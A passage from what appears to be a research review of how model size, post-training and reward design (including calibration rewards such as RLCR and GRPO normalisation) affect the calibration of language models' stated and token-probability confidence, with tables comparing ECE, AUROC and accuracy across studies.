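| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.675 | 0.489 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.544 | 41.2% | 0.541 | 0.527 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |

Accuracy rises at every step up in size. ECE falls at 15 of the 16 steps, and in Qwen2.5 on ARC it drops from 0.497 to 0.023, which is close to perfect. Judged by these two columns alone, larger models appear much better at estimating how reliable their answers are.

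The AUROC columns give little support to that conclusion. Qwen2.5 improves on both tests, but only from about 0.5 to about 0.65, and Llama's scores hardly change. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma gets 89% of the ARC questions right, but its AUROC is 0.509. Having a person check its least confident answers would therefore catch about as many errors, averaged over possible thresholds, as having them check answers picked at random. Gemma made only about 137 errors on that test, so its AUROC has a standard error of nearly 0.03. On TruthfulQA the same model reaches 0.640, the highest value on that test.

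### Accuracy catching up with a fixed confidence

Shen traces the fall in ECE to stated confidence staying high regardless of model size. The median is between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. For the earlier imaginary model, whose stated confidence is always 90%, an accuracy of a gives an ECE of |0.90 − a| and a Brier score of a · 0.1² + (1 − a) · 0.9².

| Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
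|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | +55 points | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| 60% | +30 points | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0 points | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 98% | −8 points | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.5 |

If the rows are four model sizes evaluated on the same test, calibration appears to improve with scale until accuracy passes 90%, then worsen slightly. If they are one model evaluated on four tests, from hardest to easiest, the model is badly overconfident on the hardest and underconfident on the easiest. In both cases, the model's confidence does not indicate which answers are wrong. Using the Brier score instead of ECE does not help, because it also improves as accuracy rises, in this case all the way down the table.

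Although real models vary their confidence a little, ECE can never be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. If confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, ECE equals that gap, so adding ECE to accuracy gives mean confidence. For Qwen2.5 on ARC, this sum is about 83% at 0.5 billion parameters and 94% at 14 billion. Mean confidence thus rose by about 11 points while accuracy rose by 58, so the 47-point fall in ECE came from higher accuracy, not lower confidence. ECE rose at only one step, from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on ARC, where the sum increased from about 88% to 98%, more than the gain in accuracy.

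The same sums suggest that these models' confidence changes little with difficulty. For each of the eleven models, the sums for ARC and TruthfulQA are within 3.4 points of each other. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma got 73% right on one test and 41% on the other, but its confidence seems to have averaged about 95% on both.

A fairer test of size would compare models at equal accuracy. The table contains one pair that comes close, in Qwen2.5. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 66.5% on ARC with an ECE of 0.210, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 69.2% on TruthfulQA with an ECE of 0.211. The larger model had almost the same calibration error when harder questions brought its accuracy near the smaller model's. Its AUROC was higher, 0.58 against 0.49, so size may have improved discrimination somewhat. But this is weak evidence, because it comes from a single pair and the two sets of questions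 differ in kind as well as in difficulty.

Two other papers raise similar doubts about ECE. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that ECE and Brier scores generally fell as models got better at answering open-ended questions, but warned that this may largely reflect higher accuracy. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), which covered 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, noted that ECE can fall in instruction-tuned models even when their expressed confidence tracks their token probabilities no better. Agreement between expressed confidence and token probabilities rose with size in base models and levelled off in tuned ones.

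The predicted underconfidence on easy questions does occur. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven commercial and open models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. Official life tables supplied the true probability. With a margin of 20 years, the models stated an average of 80.5%, while the true figure was 92.0%. With a margin of one year, they stated 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. The models' confidence fell as the task got harder, but by less than the true probability did. All the models except the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were also underconfident on two easy sets, one of science questions and one of reading comprehension.

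The life-expectancy test is also useful because even the best possible guesses would succeed only 56.8% of the time on average, so a larger model has little accuracy to gain. Between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 48.4% to 53.5%, but mean confidence rose from 59.9% to 72.0%, and ECE worsened from 0.142 to 0.185. This series has only two sizes, but the result is what one would expect if the usual improvement in calibration depends on accuracy having room to rise.

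Results on mathematics are also mixed. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) tests Qwen3 at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with one training run per size. Before any further training, accuracy rose from 27% in the smallest model to 44% in the largest, while AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.64. After reinforcement learning that also rewarded calibration of the models' stated confidence, accuracy again rose with size, but the larger models were no better calibrated. Their ECE was 0.145, 0.186 and 0.167 in order of size.

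Token probabilities may indicate errors better than stated confidence does at these sizes. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), a classifier built on features of the answer probabilities detected errors with an AUROC of 0.68 for Qwen3 at 0.6 billion parameters and 0.77 at 1.7 billion. Stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.52 for Shen's two smallest Qwen2.5 models, which are similar in size. The model generations and methods differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but small models may contain usable information about their errors that their stated confidence does not reflect.

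### Earlier series, measured by token probability

The belief that larger language models are better calibrated is older than chat models. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reported that larger models were usually more accurate and better calibrated, whereas larger image classifiers had been worse calibrated. It suggested that language models' huge training sets explained the difference. Kadavath and colleagues then found that calibration improved steadily with model size on questions with lettered options, which made the claim well known.

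*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested Pythia, a family of base models built for research, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Every Pythia model was trained on the same text in the same order, so this is about as well controlled a size comparison as exists. The three tasks were predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

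The effect of size depended on the task. On ordinary text, ECE was below 0.1 at every size and differed little between the smallest and largest models. On names, accuracy and calibration both improved clearly with size. On MMLU, all the models did only slightly better than guessing, but ECE fell with each increase in size. The larger models were less confident because they spread their probability more evenly over the options, and this lowered their ECE. The reverse happened in Shen's chat models, where accuracy changed but confidence did not.

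Zhu and colleagues thought the larger models might be more aware of their own limits. The models could also just be spreading probability more evenly over the four options, which brings confidence closer to an accuracy near chance without distinguishing the questions a model can answer from those it can't. The researchers repeated their tests on four other families and found steady improvement with size in Llama 2, FLAN-T5 and OPT, with exceptions in the original LLaMA.

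They also tracked a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model through training. On ordinary text, its ECE settled at a low level early, while its accuracy kept rising. A model can therefore be well calibrated even when it predicts poorly, as we would expect from the theory in the previous section for the task a model is trained on.

Newer evidence on ordinary text is consistent with this. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, fitted corrections to the next-token probabilities of 45 base models and measured how much the corrections lowered log-loss on unseen text. The reduction was below 0.34% for every model. In Pythia, a correction by a small neural network lowered log-loss by 0.00198 bits per byte at 14 million parameters and by 0.00057 at 12 billion. A simpler correction, which adjusted only the probability of the most likely token,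 lowered it slightly more in the largest model than in the smallest. Because the reductions were small at every size, larger models had little room to improve, although a better correction might reveal more miscalibration.

*LITCAB* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023), the other 2023 study, looked at complete answers. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which keeps long answers from scoring low merely for being long. On three sets of short factual questions, mean ECE fell from 0.136 to 0.124 to 0.109 as LLaMA grew from 7 to 13 to 30 billion parameters. But on one of those sets, Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, the 30-billion-parameter model had the worst ECE of the three model sizes, at 0.169. Llama 2's calibration on school science questions also got slightly worse between 7 and 13 billion parameters. For longer answers, Liu and colleagues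 found no reliable benefit of size.

GPT-2 XL, the smallest and oldest model tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, had the lowest mean ECE on the short questions, about 0.06. Even among the more confident half of its answers, only 6% were right on Natural Questions and 10% on TriviaQA. Its ECE was low because it was seldom confident as well as seldom right, so ranking the models by ECE would have put the least useful one first.

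### Entropy calibration over long text

All these results concern single answers or single tokens. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, asked how calibration over long passages changes with size, and used a measure that needs no answer key:

entropy calibration error = | entropy of the model's own text − log-loss on human text |

Both terms are averages per token. The entropy is the loss the model would have if its own probabilities were correct, and the second term is its actual loss on human-written text. The measure gives one number for a whole collection of text and detects when a model drifts into text that is too random or too repetitive. Unlike ECE, it does not sort answers by confidence, and it cannot show whether any particular statement deserves trust.

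Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families: Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Llama 3 from 1 to 70 billion, Llama 2 from 7 to 70 billion, and Pythia from 410 million to 12 billion. The models continued 5,000 passages from each of three sources (Wikipedia, short stories and solutions to programming contests) for up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy was higher than log-loss, and the gap widened as the text went on. The likely reason is that errors build up, because a model that produces an odd token has to continue from it and becomes less certain about everything that follows.

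To see how this should depend on scale, they considered a toy model that goes off the rails whenever it produces a token it saw exactly once in training. If the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing such a token after training on m tokens shrinks in proportion to

m^(1/α − 1)

For ordinary prose, α is close to 1 and the exponent is close to 0, because more training data always brings in more rare words. The stories had an α of 1.11, which gives an exponent of −0.10. The code, where rare tokens make up less of the text, had an α of 1.5 and an exponent of −0.33.

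With an exponent of −0.10, the error falls very slowly with scale. A tenfold increase in scale leaves 10^−0.10 ≈ 0.79 of the error, and reducing the error tenfold would take a ten-billion-fold increase. With an exponent of −0.33, a tenfold increase removes more than half of the error, and a thousandfold increase removes about nine tenths.

The measured exponents, fitted against model size, were close to these predictions. In Llama 2 and Pythia, they were around 0 for the two kinds of prose and −0.2 for code. In Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, they were around −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code. At the rates for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, scaling from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters would roughly halve the error on prose and cut it by more than four fifths on code. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three sources of text are too few to establish that the frequency of rare tokens causes the difference.

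In long prose, increasing model size reduces miscalibration only slightly. Larger models predict human text better, so their log-loss is lower, but the entropy of their own text also falls, and most of the gap between the two remains. Size helped more in Shen's models because their confidence was high and nearly constant, so rising accuracy narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy.

### What a family series holds constant

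Comparing sizes within a family removes many differences between developers, such as the tokenizer, the prompt format and the general post-training approach, but it does not isolate size. Shen's Llama series combines two releases, 3.2 for the two smaller models and 3.1 for the largest. Meta made the smaller ones partly by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one. A distilled model might inherit some of the larger model's calibration, which would make size seem to matter less than it does. The software can also vary. Liu and colleagues ran the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA with weights compressed to about four bits, and the smaller models without this compression.

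Training data is probably the most serious confounder. Cao and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 scale better than the older families because their training data changed, especially through a late stage of training on cleaner and less varied text, but only Pythia's training details are public. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' results allow a more direct comparison, because their 45 models included some of matching size trained on two different public text collections, C4 and Dolma. At about 1.3 billion parameters, a correction that rescaled each token separately improved the C4 model by 1.18 thousandths of a bit per byte and the Dolma model by 0.21. Both gains are tiny, but the difference between them is much larger than the change within either collection from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, a nearly sevenfold increase in size. The gain also changed in opposite directions in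 the two collections as size increased.

Pythia avoids most of these problems, but its models are base models from 2023 that can barely answer MMLU questions. Outside researchers don't have access to the series that would matter most for deployment, which is several sizes of a current frontier model with the same data and post-training. The leading developers seldom publish even parameter counts. The largest model Shen tested has 14 billion parameters. Above that size, Qwen2.5's AUROC might keep rising slightly or level off as Llama's did, and a lower ECE in a larger model would not show which had happened.

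## Training: comparisons of models built from the same base

Comparing models of different sizes doesn't control for the later stages of training. To study those stages, researchers compare a base model with the chat or reasoning model that its developer built from it. The two share their size, architecture and original training text, so a difference in calibration should come from the later training. However, researchers often prompt them differently, because a base model usually needs worked examples to answer in the required form, while an instruction-tuned model needs only an instruction.

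### Thirty models, three measures

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Hefan Zhang and five colleagues tested 16 base models and 14 instruction-tuned ones from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Eight of the ten tasks had fixed options, including judging grammar, recognising paraphrases and answering MMLU questions, while TriviaQA and CoQA allowed free answers. With each answer, the models gave a confidence score from 0 to 10. The researchers divided this score by 10 and compared it with an internal measure, either the probability of the chosen option or, for free answers, the semantic entropy of five samples.

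Two properties were measured besides calibration. Association is the correlation between stated and internal confidence across questions, and closeness in value is how near the two are on a common scale. Neither measures how often the model is right. If a model's stated confidence were always 30 points above its internal confidence, the association would be perfect but the values would not be close.

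| Tasks with fixed options | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated and internal confidence | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between them | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The clearest difference is that the base models are better calibrated. The correlation between the two kinds of confidence was higher in the tuned models, but this could be chance (p = 0.054). Averaged over all settings, the correlation was 0.135, so on a typical task one kind of confidence accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other.

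The paper also reports a pooled correlation of 0.26 for base models and about 0 for tuned ones, which seems to reverse the first row of the table. Zhang and colleagues calculated these figures by averaging both kinds of confidence over all the questions in each combination of task, model and prompt, then correlating the averages. The pooled figures therefore show whether stated confidence is higher in combinations where internal confidence is higher. A system that chooses which questions to defer needs the correlation across individual questions, which is weak in both groups.

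The researchers attribute this to scores bunching together. The tuned models gave their chosen option an average probability of 0.88, compared with 0.57 to 0.60 for the base models, and their stated scores also clustered near the top. When nearly every question gets the same score, there is little variation to correlate. This would also explain why association rose with size in base models but stayed flat or fell in tuned ones. Larger base models used a wider range of scores, while larger tuned models had option probabilities closer to 1.

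New versions of a family can change the spread of scores too. Association was 0.340 in Qwen2.5 but 0.218 in Qwen3, and the standard deviation of stated scores fell from 1.23 points in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to 0.71 in the Qwen3 base model of the same size. The ECE of stated confidence hardly differed between the two generations (0.144 and 0.151), so a test of calibration alone would not have shown the change. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, both association and spread increased.

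In a regression over 363 settings, a wider spread of scores was associated with higher correlation but also with a greater distance between stated and internal confidence, so a wider spread does not make scores calibrated. Once the regression included the mean and spread of the scores, whether a model was tuned made little difference. Tuning could still be harmful, because it may be what bunches the scores, and controlling for spread removes that effect from the estimate.

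On TriviaQA, the tuned model's stated confidence followed semantic entropy more closely than the base model's in nine of ten Llama and Mistral pairs. In Llama 2 7B, for example, the correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.43 with tuning. But the example answers in the prompt had random confidence scores, and a base model may have continued the random pattern.

### Does post-training help or harm?

Zhang and colleagues' result agrees with OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 and with the damage DPO did in the Mistral lineage. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, the 80-model study by Linwei Tao and colleagues, found the opposite in Qwen3, where ECE and AUROC were better for token probability, numerical confidence and hedging words.

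Another study found severe harm in the Qwen3 family, so Qwen3 is not simply an exception. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested five pairs of models on 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. They measured a model's confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

| Base → tuned | Accuracy | ECE | Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence |
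|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 |

Lower accuracy accounts for only part of the rise in ECE. In Qwen3 8B, accuracy fell by 8 points but ECE rose by 36 points, so confidence must have risen considerably.

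The studies may conflict over token probability partly because they counted different tokens. Tao and colleagues averaged over the whole response, which included a short chain of reasoning, while Huang and colleagues used only the answer. The probability of the connecting words in an explanation is a weak indicator of whether the final answer is right, so the two measures could move in opposite directions in the same model. Tao and colleagues also used a different task, MMLU-Pro, which is a harder successor to MMLU with many reasoning questions. If post-training raised accuracy there, ECE could fall even with confidence unchanged, for the reason given in the previous section, but that would not directly explain the better AUROC.

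Tao and Zhang both asked models to state their confidence as a number, so differences in signal cannot explain the conflict over stated confidence. But Zhang and colleagues tested only one tuned Qwen3 model, so most of their evidence of harm comes from other models with different post-training.

Their prompts may also have favoured the base models. The prompts for base models included worked examples with confidence scores of 5 and 6, or 4 and 5, while those for tuned models included a single score of 2 to show the format. A base model that imitates its examples will give middling scores, which would make it look less overconfident on tasks it often gets wrong. Wording can also shift the scores. In a test on three models, telling the model that its last answer was perfect raised its mean stated confidence from 8.43 to 8.81 out of 10 and halved the correlation between stated and internal confidence.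 Insults and irrelevant sentences had similar but smaller effects on stated confidence.

The example scores cannot explain the harm to token probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues removed the scores and stopped asking for confidence, the ECE of the option probabilities was still higher in tuned models (0.294) than in base models (0.122).

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of chat formatting by giving tuned models the same bare prompts as base models. They conclude that changes to the model's weights account for most of the increase in confident errors, but their counts do not support this. In Qwen3 8B, the base model made 92 such errors, while the tuned model made 924 with chat formatting and 378 without it. Only about a third of the increase remained with the bare prompt, compared with about half in Mistral 7B and a seventh in Llama 3 8B. The paper's two sets of counts for Qwen3 also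 disagree, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. Post-training still increased confident errors in all three models under identical prompts, but formatting also had a large effect.

Base models have trouble following instructions, which probably affected the 80-model study by Tao and colleagues, who used one prompt template for every model and discarded answers in the wrong format. If base models broke the format more often, their remaining answers were a selected sample. The base models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested also stated their confidence poorly, although their letter probabilities were well calibrated. Post-training could therefore improve a model's stated confidence by teaching it to carry out the request, while making its token probabilities less well calibrated.

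Differences in training loss are another possible cause. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) trained one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate example responses, lowered mean ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. They report that DPO and a form of reinforcement learning made confidence less reliable. This fits the theory that log-loss favours calibration, but the training data covered all seven test tasks, including questions about whether the model's own answers were right. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can repair calibration on tasks it covers, but doesn't show whether the repair would extend to other tasks.

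SFT can also degrade a model's confidence estimates. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined 216 combinations of dataset, model and confidence measure and found that fine-tuning could substantially change the quality of confidence. A score for how well confidence identifies the answers to reject fell by as much as 0.290 from one pass through the training data to the next. The best confidence measure also depended on the number of passes. Developers who fine-tune a model on their own data therefore need to retest its confidence, even if they don't use reinforcement learning.

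The evidence that post-training usually harms the calibration of short-answer probabilities is fairly strong, since it comes from GPT-4 and from Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Some tuned models are still well calibrated. For example, Xie and colleagues found ECEs between 0.016 and 0.086 for the tuned model GLM-4 9B on four classification tasks. For stated confidence, the results depend so much on the prompt that it is still unclear whether post-training helps or harms calibration.

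### Rewarding only right answers

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Declining to answer also gets 0, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than declining. Stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so nothing in training corrects a model that outputs 100% confidence for every answer.

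In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested the effect by training the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. These questions require facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of them. They trained one version with a reward for right answers alone and another with their modified reward, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which also scores the model's stated confidence.

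| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other question sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, rewarding only right answers lowered ECE, but only because the model got more questions right, so the drop does not contradict the claim that such training harms calibration. The ECE of 0.37 is exactly the model's error rate, its Brier score is also 0.37, and its AUROC is 0.50. A model that reported 100% confidence in every answer would produce the same figures. On the other question sets, accuracy barely changed and calibration got worse.

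The model's token probabilities still helped distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. On HotpotQA, the average token probability of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the RLCR model's stated confidence, but the probabilities were far too high (ECE of 0.36).

A newer model shows the same pattern. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a reward only for correct answers. ECE fell slightly on eight mathematics sets, from 0.344 to 0.315, but rose on eight non-mathematics sets, from 0.469 to 0.515. The agreement covers two generations of one family, so it is only modest evidence of transfer. Ma and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B in the same way, found that calibration worsened even in mathematics. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult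 American competition, mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and their measure of calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

### Adding a proper scoring rule

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The Brier score is one example. RLCR subtracts it from the reward for a right answer:

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

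p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

which is highest at q = p, where it equals p². With a 60% chance of being right, a model earns 0.36 on average by stating 60% and only 0.20 by stating 100%. Because p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, the honest 60% answer would earn −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. The logarithmic score is also proper, but even when it is combined with the reward for right answers, the honest 60% answer would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, less than the deliberately wrong one. Damani and colleagues prove that combining the Brier score with that reward avoids this problem because the Brier penalty is bounded.

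RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and brought ECE down to 0.03. Most of the calibration gain came from the reward rather than from the instruction to analyse uncertainty before stating confidence. Without that analysis, the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09, while adding the analysis to the model rewarded only for right answers lowered its ECE slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR also improved calibration on the six other question sets, but its ECE there was 0.21, seven times the HotpotQA figure.

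Wang and colleagues reproduced the benefit in Qwen3-8B, where RLCR lowered ECE to 0.145 in mathematics and 0.312 elsewhere. They argue that the confidence levels a model tends to give before training limit what the reward can achieve. In samples from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model produces, so a model that almost never outputs "30%" gets almost no chance to learn when 30% would be right. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39 points lower on one mathematics set than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only about 10 points lower. They also state that AUROC did not rise during training, but their results table shows an increase from 0.719 to 0.824 in mathematics, so the model became better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

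Their remedy is to add an SFT stage before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, its right answers get a target of 65% and its wrong ones 15%. They then balance the training data so that all confidence levels appear equally often. After this SFT stage, RLCR reached an ECE of 0.086 in mathematics and 0.182 elsewhere. On Gemma 4 E2B, the added stage lowered RLCR's mean ECE over six question sets from 0.234 to 0.125, so the method also worked in a second model family.

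The learning algorithm also affects calibration. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. It divides each reward's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found that models trained with GRPO made overconfident predictions of chance outcomes, such as the results of biological experiments. Models trained with two other reinforcement learning algorithms made well-calibrated predictions, as did models trained with GRPO without this division.

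A simple case shows how the division can cause overconfidence. Suppose an event happens 60% of the time, the model's predictions cluster around 80%, and the reward is the negative Brier score. When the event happens, the reward increases with the prediction at a rate of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. When it does not, the reward decreases at a rate of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The average effect is

0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 1.6 = −0.40

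which correctly pushes the prediction down. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two pushes equally strong. The more frequent outcome then wins, and the prediction climbs towards 100%. Damani and colleagues also left out this division, so a developer who added their reward to standard GRPO might not get the same results.

Training on human preferences raises a related problem. The reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. If the reward model scores confident responses more highly, the language model will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right. Damani and colleagues note that *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2025) included stated confidence scores in the reward model's training.

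### Are reasoning models better calibrated?

Despite these problems with rewards, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found better calibration in finished reasoning models. They compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with instruction-tuned models from the same four bases, on six question sets. The reasoning model had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons. That count may be wrong, because the paper gives identical results for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode.

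Higher accuracy does not explain the reasoning models' better calibration. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen, a model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, had nearly the same accuracy (71.8% and 72.7%), but the ECE was 0.129 for Qwen2.5-Instruct and 0.042 for R1-Distill-Qwen. On another set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was 7 points less accurate than the ordinary version but better calibrated. Tao and colleagues also found that Qwen3's thinking mode improved calibration at every size they compared.

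The improvement seems to depend on what the model writes while reasoning. Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning on TriviaQA to remove the alternatives it had considered and its changes of direction, then asked for its answer and confidence again. ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161, while accuracy hardly changed. Removing only hedging phrases such as "I think" raised ECE to 0.109 but also raised AUROC, from 0.782 to 0.837. Showing the ordinary GLM-4 three examples of exploratory reasoning lowered its ECE from 0.150 to 0.029 without further training.

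These results are compatible with the harm found in the reward experiments. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with other post-trained models, so they did not test whether either kind was better calibrated than its base. The reasoning also differed. Damani and colleagues' model, rewarded only for right answers, wrote an average of just 92 tokens per HotpotQA question, which leaves little room for weighing alternatives. Longer reasoning does not guarantee good calibration, though, since Wang and colleagues found bunched, overconfident scores in reasoning models from three families.

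Making a model reason for longer may not improve calibration either. Yoon and colleagues forced reasoning models to continue after they had finished and found no consistent improvement. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that larger reasoning budgets increased overconfidence. Their models judged how confident experts were in statements about climate and health, which is a different task from estimating the chance that their own answers were right. The best reasoning models reached 48.7% accuracy, while a system that could search for evidence reached 89.3%, so the models probably lacked information that more reasoning could not supply. To separate the possible causes, *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) defines an overconfidence gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, at budgets from 0 to about 2,000 tokens. The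 gap widens when extra reasoning raises confidence more than accuracy.

The effect of training can also depend on when one measures confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that confidence measured during reasoning was most useful for deciding when to stop early in models trained with SFT, while confidence in completed chains of reasoning was most useful for choosing among them in models trained with reinforcement learning. After on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's corrections to its own output, confidence tended to be higher in incorrect completed chains, so keeping the most confident ones made the final answers worse.

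## Surveys of many models from different developers

Surveys test models from many developers on the same questions. A finding that recurs across developers is less likely to be a quirk of one model family, but the models differ in so many ways that researchers can rarely tell from a survey why their results differ. Comparisons within one family, or between a model and its own base, cover fewer developers but help to isolate the effect of size or training.

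### Five surveys

The largest survey, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao et al., May 2025), tested 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on the 12,032 multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. A single prompt asked for a short analysis with hedging wherever the model was unsure, then an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Each response could therefore supply three measures of confidence: the stated number, the average token probability and the hedging words. To score the hedging, another model, Llama 4 Maverick, read the response with the number removed and judged how certain it sounded.

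Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, publishing their plan before they collected results. Besides questions about life expectancy, the eleven models answered true-or-false trivia, school science questions, reading comprehension questions and logic puzzles from a law school admission test. In a sixth set, the models judged prewritten answers, about half of which were false.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 200 four-option questions. They wrote the questions themselves and kept them private to keep them out of training data. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times.

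Cacioli (2026) conducted the last two surveys, asking models to state their confidence as a number without any reasoning. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* measured discrimination in 33 models from eight families on 1,500 MMLU questions. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* is a smaller, preregistered test of whether stated confidence carries any usable information in seven small models, using 524 TriviaQA questions.

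| | Tao and colleagues | Michael and colleagues | ffrench-Constant and colleagues | Cacioli's atlas | Cacioli's small-model test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident on average? | Yes, most of all weak models | Yes, but not on easy sets | Some models; the best is underconfident | Not measured | Yes |
| Stated numbers bunched? | Around 90% in Qwen3 | At multiples of 5% | In some models | At 90% or more in Gemma 3 | At 95% or more |
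| Can accuracy and quality of confidence diverge? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Best models | Grok 3, Qwen3 in reasoning mode | Depends on the question set | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mostly Claude models | None adequate |
| Best signal | Hedging words | Stated numbers, narrowly | Only numbers tested | Only numbers tested | Neither numbers nor categories worked |
| Best subjects | Reasoning subjects | Not compared | Mathematics | Law, medicine and other professions | Not compared |

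The answers mostly agree in the first three rows but not in the last three. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) similarly summarises earlier evaluations as finding systematic overconfidence, large effects of the prompt, and no way of asking for confidence that is best everywhere.

### Overconfidence and where it reverses

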